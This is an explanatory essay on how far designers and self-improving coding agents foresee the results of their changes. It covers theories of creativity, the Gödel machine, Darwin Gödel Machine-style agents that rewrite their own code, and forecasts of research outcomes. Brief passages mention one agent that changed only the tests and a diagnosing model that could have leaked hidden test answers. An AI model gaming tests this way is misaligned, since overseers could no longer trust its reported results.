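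Many cases lie in between. A programmer with a hunch might have p = 0.5 and v = 0.5, which gives the right fix a sightedness of 0.25. Even knowing only that exactly one option must work gives some sightedness. When James Watson tried to fit the four bases of DNA together, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) puts Watson's prior knowledge at about 0.25 for each. If the ignorant proposer knew the same about the four fixes, the right one would score 0.25 × 1 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

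Sightedness differs from foresight, however. The formula measures how much the proposer knew, not how they knew it. A programmer who has fixed this bug so often that the correction comes automatically and one who works it out from the code both score 1. Simonton accepts this, and says that perfectly sighted ideas are routine or habitual. The thief who dials 1207 for the second time is also fully sighted by this measure.

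A programmer also scores nothing under the formula for correctly rejecting a bad idea. If she sees that rounding up would misstate every sale, and so never proposes it, her p and u for that fix are both 0, and so is her sightedness. Simonton calls such knowledge "implicit expertise" and considers it trivial as a form of sightedness. But it matters in a designer, who has to notice in time that a change would do harm.

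The value of v also depends on when it is measured. The ignorant proposer can find out which fix works without running the program, by imagining a three-day month. The faulty code adds days 1 and 2, then stops when it reaches day 3. Starting at day 0 or rounding up still leaves out day 3, and adding an average day only guesses at its value. Stopping after the last day includes it. Before this exercise v was 0 for all four fixes, and afterwards it is close to 1. The ideas were blind when they occurred to the proposer, but the edit that follows is not. If Campbell is right, a designer's foresight lies largely in this test between having an idea and acting on it.

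### Whether human ideas are blind to begin with

A critic would say that even the list of four fixes wasn't blind, because whoever wrote it understood roughly what kind of thing could be wrong. All four fixes change the calculation, and that understanding had ruled out many other changes, such as changing the colour of the screen, before any test began.

Kronfeldner develops this objection with the case of August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both to think of the ring and to judge it. Biologists call a mutation undirected if its chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether it would be useful. Kekulé's idea wasn't undirected in this sense, because part of what made it a good idea also made it likely to occur to him. Kronfeldner calls this overlap "coupling". She adds that experts generally do better than novices on problems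 that need a creative solution, which would be odd if knowledge played no part in producing ideas.

She also distinguishes three meanings of "blind". A variant may be random, meaning that all variants are equally likely, undirected, like a mutation, or merely unjustified, meaning that nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Kekulé's ring was unjustified when he thought of it, but it was neither random nor undirected.

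Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are wise. He replied that we still have to explain how they came to be wise in advance, and that "wise or stupid, restraints on the search space do not explain novel solutions". Knowing where to look narrows the search, but what remains must still be searched by trial and error. In 1974 he suggested "unjustified" as a better word than "blind". Kronfeldner objects that this saves the theory by leaving it with almost no content, since hardly anyone denies that new ideas can turn out to be wrong.

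Stein and Lipton (1989) defend Campbell differently, by arguing that biological evolution is biased too. A half-wing makes some later changes to the body possible and rules out others, much as existing knowledge does for ideas. Kronfeldner answers that a bias left over from past selection is different from one that responds to the present problem. The simulated insects' evolvability gave them the same range of bodies whatever came next, whereas a programmer has different ideas about different bugs. She seems to be right, and this is a substantial difference between a designer and a lineage.

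Some defenders have suggested that the blind part happens unconsciously. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night on which ideas collided in crowds until pairs locked together, and he supposed that the unconscious mind forms great numbers of useless combinations that never reach awareness. Simonton once held a similar theory. The evidence for it is weak. Kronfeldner cites experiments by the psychologist Colleen Seifert and colleagues in which insight was more likely when people got stuck on a problem and then came across a relevant clue during a break. Taking a longer break did not help by itself.

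Simonton later replied by giving up the comparison with mutation. The theory does not depend on Darwin's, since the philosopher Alexander Bain described invention as trial and error in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Without the comparison, blindness can be a matter of degree, as it is with eyesight. Simonton defines the creativity of an idea as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), so a creative idea is unlikely to occur to the person, useful, and surprising when it works. The programmer's hunch, with p and v both at 0.5 and u at 1, scores 0.25 for creativity and 0.25 for sightedness, so it is partly guided and partly blind.

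Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, as Kronfeldner herself says. Simonton's conclusion that highly creative ideas can't be highly sighted follows from his definitions, so it isn't evidence about how people think. But his theory also makes testable predictions. If people don't know how good their ideas are when they have them, the best idea should be as likely to come late in a series as early, and people should often return to ideas they had put aside. Simonton finds such backtracking in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He concedes that single cases can't confirm the theory, and that it would be wrong as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt. Settling this would take a large, representative collection of well-documented cases, which he says would be worth compiling.

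### Where the inner model comes from

A mental test is only as reliable as the programmer's understanding of how the code behaves. A programmer who wrongly believes that this kind of loop includes its last day would trace all four fixes carefully and still reject the right one.

The model can be imperfect and still help. Suppose a programmer thinks of the four fixes in random order, checks each mentally and tries the first that passes. With no mental check, the first attempt would succeed 25% of the time. If the check passes the right fix 80% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, the first attempt succeeds about 59% of the time. If the check instead passes the right fix 20% of the time and each wrong one 80% of the time, success drops to about 6%, and the programmer would do better to choose at random. Dennett claims only that Popperian creatures' first moves are better than chance.

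People's models mostly predict better than chance, which Campbell explains by earlier selection. Trial and error in a person's own life produced some of the knowledge in the model, other people's trials produced more, and natural selection produced the brain that stores it. Dennett makes the same point by calling foresight a crane, his term for a source of good design that was itself built by earlier and simpler processes. He contrasts cranes with skyhooks, which would produce good design without having been built by such processes, and he thinks no skyhooks exist.

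Designers can also correct their models if they see how their designs turn out. *Scientific Creativity* (2021), another of Simonton's papers, describes thinkers who pick the best option by a thought experiment and then test it in the world. If it does worse than expected, they have to revise the model as well as the idea. The programmer who misunderstood the loop would discover the mistake from a wrong total.

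Campbell calls the inner model a substitute for the world, but *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that he leaves out the main thing, which is what makes it a substitute. The paper looks for the answer in how the substitute regulates behaviour and internal states, and argues that a theory of selection can't supply it because such a theory leaves out how the system is organised. The objection has some force, because a stored habit can also produce a record of success, so a history of selection doesn't show that there is a model. Campbell could reply that he was explaining where the fit between thought and world comes from, and that how it works is a matter for psychology. That seems a fair division of labour, but it still doesn't explain what makes the model a substitute for the world.

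### How far the designers of software see

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett treats digital technology as the standard example of what he calls top-down intelligent design. His engineer, who thinks through everything a lift might have to do, is close to an ideal designer. The computer scientist Edward Lee disagrees in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM. He points out that a lift controller is a simple program. Wikipedia, Facebook, banking systems and smartphone software took decades of revision and many failures, and nobody planned them in their current form.

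Lee borrows a comparison from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every fishing boat in Brittany is a copy of another boat. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and one could say that the sea fashions the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers perhaps fashioned Snapchat in the same sense. He makes a similar point about the internet. The American defence research agency ARPA paid for a few of its underlying protocols, but even those emerged from many failed experiments, and ARPA had little to do with web pages, search engines or YouTube.

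Programmers also start from things they did not design. They combine existing modules, using languages and tools that have survived long competition with others. Earlier software even shapes their idea of what a program might be for. Lee compares programming partly to design and partly to animal breeding. He grants that software for aircraft and lifts is more thoroughly planned, though it too has a history of revision.

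This is an opinion piece, and Lee doesn't count how many design decisions turned out as their makers expected. Even if selection shaped a whole population of designs, the individual designs may have been made with foresight. Some boats survived the sea and others didn't, but all their builders meant them to float and presumably knew a good deal about floating. A firm that releases ten products and keeps one may have known that most would fail, but not which ones. Lee describes software as a mixture of evolution and planning.

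His examples suggest that the planning is mostly short-range. A programmer can trace a loop through a three-day month and know what it will do. Predicting what millions of people will do with a photo-sharing program is much harder, and no inner model seems to be very good at it. A comparison between software and human designers should therefore use people who foresee the next step fairly well and distant results poorly, rather than Dennett's lift engineer.

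Changes in software engineering fit this picture. Under the older "waterfall" approach, a team specified the whole program before building and testing it. Lee notes that teams now mostly build a little, see how it works and revise the plan. These teams still have to think ahead, but only as far as the next release.

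## Program search that tries candidates and keeps the best

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes in detail the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after working out the consequences for the rest of its existence. This is the opposite extreme from a team that plans one release ahead. The self-improving programs that researchers run mostly try a change, score it and then decide whether to keep it. How much foresight they have depends on what happens before the scoring.

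### A rewrite that needs a proof

Schmidhuber's machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and need not do this well. The other, the proof searcher, generates possible replacements for the machine's code and tries to prove theorems about them. A replacement may change any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and what counts as a reward.

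The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the expected value given the axioms. The machine switches to a replacement only after it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep running the present code)

The utility of keeping the present code includes every better replacement it might find later, because that code would go on searching. Suppose a replacement makes the machine faster by deleting the proof searcher. The machine can adopt it only if it can prove that the extra speed is worth more than everything the searcher would have gone on to find. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative.

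This design has all three marks of foresight. The machine bases its choice on a description of what the rewrite would lead to, makes that choice before the result, and would choose differently if, say, it had too little time left to make up the time spent on the rewrite. The description could still be wrong, because a valid proof from false axioms about the environment would lead the machine to a bad rewrite, much as Le Verrier used Newton's law to predict a planet that doesn't exist.

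Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite takes almost no time and doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating either utility. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must skip some good rewrites. It also can't use a proof that takes longer to find than the machine has left to run.

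Coding agents face a more ordinary obstacle, which is that nobody has the axioms needed to prove that a change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the language model's training and on the tasks, even though it looks certain to help, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms about how a huge network responds to a new tool and about the bugs that people will ask the agent to fix. Even Schmidhuber's machine can record parts of its own current state as theorems without deriving them, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

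### Random edits and proposed edits

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, applies blind variation and selection to code and uses no proofs. It keeps a population of programs, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats. A change might replace a random piece of a program with another random piece, or swap pieces between two programs.

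Blind edits are wasteful. Suppose the shop program that left out the last day of April is 60 characters long and contains the condition "day < 30". Changing 30 to 31 repairs it. An edit that replaces a random character with a random one of the 94 other keyboard characters will make that repair about once in 5,640 tries. Many of the other edits would stop the program from running. Genetic programming reduces that problem by swapping whole expressions, but its edits are still not guided by what is wrong with the program. A language model given the same code and a note that April's total was too low would probably suggest the repair straight away.

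Researchers have therefore put language models where the random edits used to be. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the models in one early system, Evolution through Large Models, as "intelligent mutation operators". The best-known early success was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023. FunSearch showed a language model some of the best versions so far of a short function, prompted it to write a new one, ran the result and kept it if it scored well. It found a larger solution than any previously known to one case of the cap set problem, which involves choosing as many points as possible so that no three lie on a line. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, could edit whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the standard method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49.

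In these systems, the language model makes useful variants more likely to appear, which Kronfeldner calls coupling. The variation is therefore less blind than in genetic programming.

### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues applied this search to a coding agent's own scaffold. Their Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. The language model's parameters stay fixed. The first agent has only two tools: one runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files but can't edit individual lines. An archive holds every agent that still works.

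A generation begins with the choice of a parent. Each agent in the archive gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solved 50% of the tasks and has four children, one solved 40% and has none, and one solved 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The rule favours agents that score well and have few children, but even a weak agent has some chance of being chosen.

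Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent's failure on a task. It reads the parent's code, the log of the task, the attempted repair and the hidden tests that the repair did not pass. The model is prompted to suggest one improvement that would help on any project, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The parent has thus designed the child, which may design children of its own a few generations later.

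The child agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and if it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. The strongest agents attempt 140 more. Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

| Step | Information used | Does it look ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a parent | Past scores and numbers of children | No |
| Diagnose a weakness | Code and the log of a past failure | Perhaps, since the proposal concerns tasks the child has not yet attempted |
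| Edit the code | The request and the parent's code | Perhaps, if the model represents how the new code will run |
| Run the benchmark | The child's own results | Only as a trial for later use |
| Store the child | Whether it can still edit code | No |

When the researchers wrote the rule that gives agents a bonus for having few children, they expected that a weak agent may have good descendants. The rule applies that expectation to every agent in the same way.

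The results date from May 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of the test sample, and the best agent after 80 generations solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents gained an editor that could change part of a file, and they began making several attempts and having a model pick the best. Newer models and systems have far surpassed these scores, but the comparisons within the experiment are still useful.

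| Version | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the search scored about ten points lower on each benchmark, so the later agents were apparently better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of the edited copies could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent did all the editing. Selection mattered at least as much. Without an archive, a capable language model proposed improvements for 80 generations but gained only three points on one benchmark and none on the other.

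Scores fell twice in the best agent's line of descent, so a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. The archive kept the worse agents available, though nothing in the system predicted that they would have better descendants.

Since the diagnosing model saw the hidden tests, it could have passed the answers on to the child. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised answers.

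### Judging a program by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent good at fixing bugs will also be good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between these two abilities. An agent might, for instance, score well even though its code is so tangled that most further edits damage it. Their system evaluates each agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's word for an ancestor and all its descendants.

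Clade metaproductivity is an agent's potential for self-improvement, measured by the performance of its whole clade. The true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the machine has to estimate it from the tests so far. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the procedure. If the members of a clade have succeeded at S tasks and failed at F, the machine forms a probability distribution for the clade's success rate, with the mean

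(1 + S) / (2 + S + F)

The search draws a random number from each agent's distribution and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when a lineage has had few tests, so the search still picks such lineages occasionally.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have two children each, and each of the six programs has attempted 20 tasks.

| | Own successes | First child | Second child | Whole clade | Mean estimate |
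|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 5 | 24 of 60 | 25/62, or 40% |
| B | 9 | 11 | 11 | 31 of 60 | 32/62, or 52% |

A is the best program of the six. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give it about twice B's weight as a parent, because A scores higher and the two have the same number of children. But both edits to A made it worse, while both edits to B made it better. With the standard setting for the spread of its draws, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would draw a higher number for B than for A about nine times in ten. B is more promising than A for further edits, although either of B's children, which are also candidates, might be better still.

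At each step, the machine either tests an existing agent on one more task or creates a new agent, rather than putting every new agent through a fixed set of tasks. It creates one when N^α is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of task attempts so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a tree of ten agents would get its eleventh after 100 attempts.

Dairy farmers similarly judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give, and they can predict well without knowing anything about his genes. The estimate of 52% is only a count of past results, though one could say it represents, in a very thin sense, what editing B would lead to. If tomorrow's tasks were in C++ instead of Python, the estimate would stay at 52% until new results came in. For an agent without descendants, the estimate depends entirely on the agent's own score. Estimating a lineage's promise this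 way therefore amounts to keeping a longer record, and it lacks the third mark of foresight.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Such a program would know how each lineage would turn out, which would give it the foresight that the Gödel machine gets from proofs. The actual program has to rely on the tests its agents have already taken.

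The system reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a paper about scoring edits before they run. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0%, but the two systems used different language models, so the difference can't be attributed to the selection rule.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve their tools, but they can't change the diagnosis prompt, which people wrote specifically for coding. The agents' self-improvement works because a better coder is also better at editing its own code. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not make an agent better at editing its code.

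*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one program. The task agent carries out the task. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of generations left, and may change anything in the program, including its own instructions.

On Polyglot the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The researchers also tried it on tasks unlike coding, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. On that task, the median accuracy over five runs rose from 0 to 71%, although the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. When the original meta agent made every edit, the median stayed at 0. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose prompt the researchers had rewritten by hand for the task reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71%, so the self-edited procedure was at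 least roughly as good as one that people had adapted.

The researchers then moved programs from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 generations. Accuracy rose by 63 percentage points when they moved both agents, 62 when they moved only the meta agent, 10 when they moved only the task agent, and 0 when they moved neither. The meta agent had apparently learned something about improving programs that was useful outside the original tasks. Part of what it learned may have been modest, since the first grader also scored 0 because of its output format. The 10-point gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 56.

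The meta agents had added record-keeping, among other things. According to the notes stored in one run, generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer of papers but too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced. The notes included a suggestion to combine the two. According to a later note, accuracy had dropped to 52% and the program was now accepting 94% of papers. Another note, written three minutes later, gave over-correction as the cause and included new rules for rejecting papers and a target of 62–64% accuracy.

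Here the system wrote down an expected result for a particular change before testing it, which is closer to foresight than anything in the selection rules. The model may have predicted that result by working out what the new rules would do, or it may just have set a target slightly above generation 64's 61%.

In the main experiments, the program could not change the tests or how parents were chosen. The experiments also don't establish that improvement speeds up over time, as Zhang and colleagues point out. After 200 generations on the grading task, programs that began with the transferred agents reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

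### Better proposals with the same selection

An experiment that measures what informed proposals contribute has to vary the information behind them and keep the selection rule fixed. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) varied both. In its system, two parents share their logs and past edits before each proposes a change. The system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that had produced a similar number of agents scored 56.7% and 68.3%. But the system also chose parents by a new rule, which multiplies an agent's score by the square root of how much its successes differ from those of its nearest neighbours. The gains of about 14 and 20 points could therefore come from either change.

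Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) re-ran Weng's system as a baseline in *The View from Nowhere*, with the same DeepSeek models, first agent and selection rule as their own version. They changed only what the diagnosing model reads. Their version adds a step in which that model first compares how all the agents so far have done on the same task and looks for a pattern.

For example, 17 agents had attempted one bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Six had solved it, ten had submitted an empty answer, and one had changed only the tests. Earlier agents had tried allowing more retries, which didn't reliably help. By comparing the attempts, the diagnosing model found that the code that ends a session let an agent finish without checking whether it had produced an answer, so the next child included that check.

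The best agents in three Polyglot runs averaged 99.4%, against 85.6% for the baseline. In two SWE-bench runs, the averages were 75.0% against 70.0%. Yan and colleagues also checked whether the extra reading or the extra round of analysis could explain the gain. On 60 Polyglot tasks, every version with evidence from comparing the population ended between 98.3% and 100%. The versions without it ended between 90.0% and 93.3%, including one in which the diagnosing model received a separate summary of every agent. The gap was wider after two generations, when versions with the evidence scored 95.0–98.3% and those without it scored 80.0–85.0%. Selection later made up some of the difference, but this took more candidates.

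These are scores of the best agent found, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. When Yan and colleagues tested the agent that had scored 100% five more times, it averaged 96.0%, while the baseline's best agent averaged 92.0%. It was still ahead, but by just two or three tasks out of 60.

Liu and colleagues did a similar experiment with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule. That machine normally bases each edit on one failed attempt at one task. Their version can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another lineage.

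They use a simple mathematical model to explain why this should help. Suppose a task needs four abilities, such as finding the right file or checking the result, and an agent fails because one of them is faulty. An editor that sees only this failure has four suspects. If the agent also fails a second task because of the same fault, and the two tasks have only one ability in common, there is one suspect left. The chance that an edit repairs the fault is

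chance of repair = s × (faulty suspects / all suspects)

where s is the chance of a successful repair once the editor has picked the right ability. If s is 0.8, the second failure raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.8. The editor is no more skilful than before, but it has less to guess.

In the experiment, both versions made 24 edits and ran 200 tests. The original machine raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the version with comparisons reached 93.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, the original rose from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the version with comparisons reached 78.3%. Without the comparison between an agent's own attempts, the Polyglot score was 79.7%. Without the comparison between lineages, it was 74.6%, below the original machine's score even though one extra kind of evidence remained. Differences of a few points in single runs like these may therefore be noise, but the 15-point gain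 on Polyglot is harder to dismiss.

Better evidence also seems to have led to more general improvements. Liu and colleagues took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The original machine's agent scored 13.3%, down from its starting agent's 16.7%, while the agent from the version with comparisons scored 26.7%. The drop resembles the simulated insects' over-fitting, since an edit based on one failure may fix only a problem peculiar to that task.

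With selection held constant, better-informed proposals raised scores by roughly 5 to 15 points in these experiments. Changing the selection rule lowered the Darwin Gödel Machine's score by 8 to 27 points. The models and starting scores differ too much to tell whether proposals or selection matter more in general. None of these experiments included random edits, so they compare informed proposals with better-informed ones and probably understate what a language model adds to blind search.

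Unlike random mutations, the proposals depend on information about why earlier agents failed. But a model could have added the check for empty answers either by working out how a session would end with the check in place, or by recognising a familiar kind of failure and applying the usual fix. Both would produce the same child with the same score, so the scores measured in these experiments don't show which one happened.

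## Predicting whether a change will work before running it

A model's forecast reveals more about its foresight than its programs' scores do, because the model has to give the forecast before anyone knows the result. If a model can't pick the better of two changes more often than chance, it has no foresight about them that it can put into words, however good its programs turn out to be.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. One pair, for example, might describe two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. Two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing, even with a program that found related papers for them. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older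 ideas whose winners they knew. The trained model chose the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea that came out after the model's original training data ended. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, while majority votes of five specialists were right 48.9% of the time.

A published paper usually reports that its own idea beat the older ones, so a model could do well by spotting which idea was the paper's own. But accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. These gave 33 pairs with a clear winner, and the system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

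In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached 77.1% by training a much smaller model on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 61.1% without such training.

Neither of these trained systems reasoned step by step. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy stayed at about 48%. Mule and colleagues' model also did worse with reasoning, at about 71%. The most accurate systems may therefore have learned which kinds of idea tend to win, without representing what either idea would do.

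### Comparing finished programs

A finished program gives a model more information than a description of an idea. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that coding agents had written for 26 public machine learning competitions, such as telling icebergs from ships in radar images. Pairing programs for the same task gave 18,438 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 read the code and a report on the data, and picked the better program 61.5% of the time. Here reasoning did help, raising accuracy on a smaller set of pairs from 55.9% to 61.3%.

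An agent can run two programs on part of the data it already has, but the one that scores higher there wins the real test only 72.2% of the time. A model that reads the code instead improves on a coin toss by about half as much. Its accuracy falls when there are more options. Given five programs, the model ranked the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

Zheng and colleagues used these forecasts in a system called ForeAgent. It writes ten candidate improvements, compares them in pairs without running them, and runs only the most promising one. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best result in about a sixth of the time taken by the same kind of agent without forecasts, and its final results were about 6% better.

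### Learning from 2,653 experiments

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), a model has to predict how large the effect of a change will be, not just which option will win. A world model represents how the world responds to actions, and a research world model predicts how a research project will respond to a change in its code or settings. Most of these experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the world model, with no special training.

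The researchers drew on 2,653 of their own experiments in nine settings, which would have taken a single high-end chip almost 20 years to run. In six settings, they trained small language models from scratch. In two others, they gave an existing model further training in mathematics or programming, and in the last they tried to make a finished model run faster. In each experiment, they changed something in the setting's reference version, such as the training schedule, and measured the gain over that version.

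For the small language models, the measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of test text. Lower is better, so if the reference needs 1.000 bits and the changed version needs 0.980, the gain is +0.020.

The model reads a description of the setting, the reference and the exact change to the code, and predicts the gain. It can't run anything or search the web. In one condition it has only this description, and in another it also gets records of earlier experiments in the same setting, none of which tested that change.

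Wang and colleagues compared the predicted order of the changes, from best to worst, with the measured order using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If a model predicts A, B, C, D and the measured order is B, A, C, D, the correlation is 0.8. Across five settings, the average correlation was 0.506 without records and 0.774 with them.

| Setting | No records | Lookup of similar cases | Model with records |
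|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training in mathematics | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Further training in programming | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Running a finished model faster | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The lookup is a simple statistical method that relies only on past results. It finds the most similar past changes and predicts the median of their gains. The language model did better with the same records in every setting, so it was getting something from them that similarity alone doesn't provide.

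Records helped more than extra thinking did. In the first setting in the table, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.892. Among the 13 language models compared in that setting, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

In a harder version of the task, the model had no records from the setting it was making predictions about. It had to predict the effects of 71 changes from records of 244 experiments in four other settings, and the researchers removed the 71 changes and any near-duplicates from those records. They repeated the test with each of five settings as the unfamiliar one. The average rank correlation was 0.628 without records and 0.729 with them. The improvement was statistically clear in three settings but could have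 been chance in the other two.

The forecasts of size improved less. The average error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, and in one setting it grew. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) also found in early trials that language models were unreliable at forecasting exact results, so they asked the models only which of two candidates was better.

### The Muon optimizer

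An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into updates to a model's parameters during training. Nanochat, one of the nine settings, already used an optimizer called Muon in its reference version, and one of the changes to predict there was a variant of Muon.

The lookup method found similar changes in the other settings. Most had helped, so it predicted that this one would improve the result by 0.018 bits per byte. Claude, with no records, predicted that it would worsen the result by 0.035. When the researchers ran the experiment, the result worsened by 0.036.

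The likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that similar descriptions can refer to different changes. For example, adding Muon to a project that lacks it differs from altering a project already built around it. The lookup method keeps reusing old results even when the project has changed, whereas Claude's forecast suited the setting.

A miss of only 0.001 was partly luck, since Claude's average error in Nanochat without records was 0.028. The more important result is that Claude predicted a loss when most of the similar cases were gains. This is one example that the researchers chose, but the lookup method did poorly across Nanochat. Its rank correlation there was −0.17, which means its ranking tended slightly toward the reverse of the correct order. Claude scored 0.57 without records and 0.71 with the same records that the lookup method used. Claude therefore became more accurate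 with records that had failed as a guide when used only for their similarity, presumably because it took account of how the settings differed. That is the third mark of foresight, a choice that changes appropriately with the conditions.

### Using forecasts to choose

A forecast matters to a design only if a decision depends on it. Wang and colleagues simulated the choice that a research team with a small budget faces, using changes whose results they had already measured. The model picked three changes to run from each pool of 16. The loss from a poor choice is the gap between the best change in the pool and the best of the three.

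In the unfamiliar settings, random picks left an average gap of 0.0111 bits per byte. Claude's picks left an average gap of 0.0025 without records and 0.0012 with records from other settings, although those records made its pick slightly worse in one setting. Records from the same setting reduced the gap by an average of 58% compared with Claude's picks without records.

In a longer simulation in one setting, the model picked three of 16 new candidates in each of eight rounds. The best change it found was 15.8% better when it started with records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% better with records from other settings. Forecasts for 16 candidates cost about $6, while a typical experiment costs about $127.

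Foster and colleagues tried this in a working system. Their research agent writes 15 candidate programs at each step, and a language model compares them in a knockout tournament. Only the winner runs in full. In one version, the model can run pilot experiments of about five minutes before it chooses. The table gives average scores on 20 tasks, where a score of 1 matches the best published result.

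| How the system chooses among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading the code and earlier results | 0.711 |
| By reading and running short pilots | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers didn't count the time the extra runs took. Reading alone achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over random choice, and adding short pilot runs raised this to about 70%. The evidence is fairly thin, since a run with either kind of guidance beat an unguided run only about 59% of the time, and the margin of error extended almost down to 50%. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs, models were right 65–69% of the time by reading alone and 79–84% with pilot runs.

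A coding agent can also forecast the result of each step of its own work. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained one to write down, before every action, whether the next check would pass and whether that forecast could be trusted. In their illustration, an agent has to fix one failing test in a project with 242 tests. It forecasts that changing what a function returns will fix that test but break the three other places that use the function, while adding a default value will make all 242 tests pass. It therefore adds the default value.

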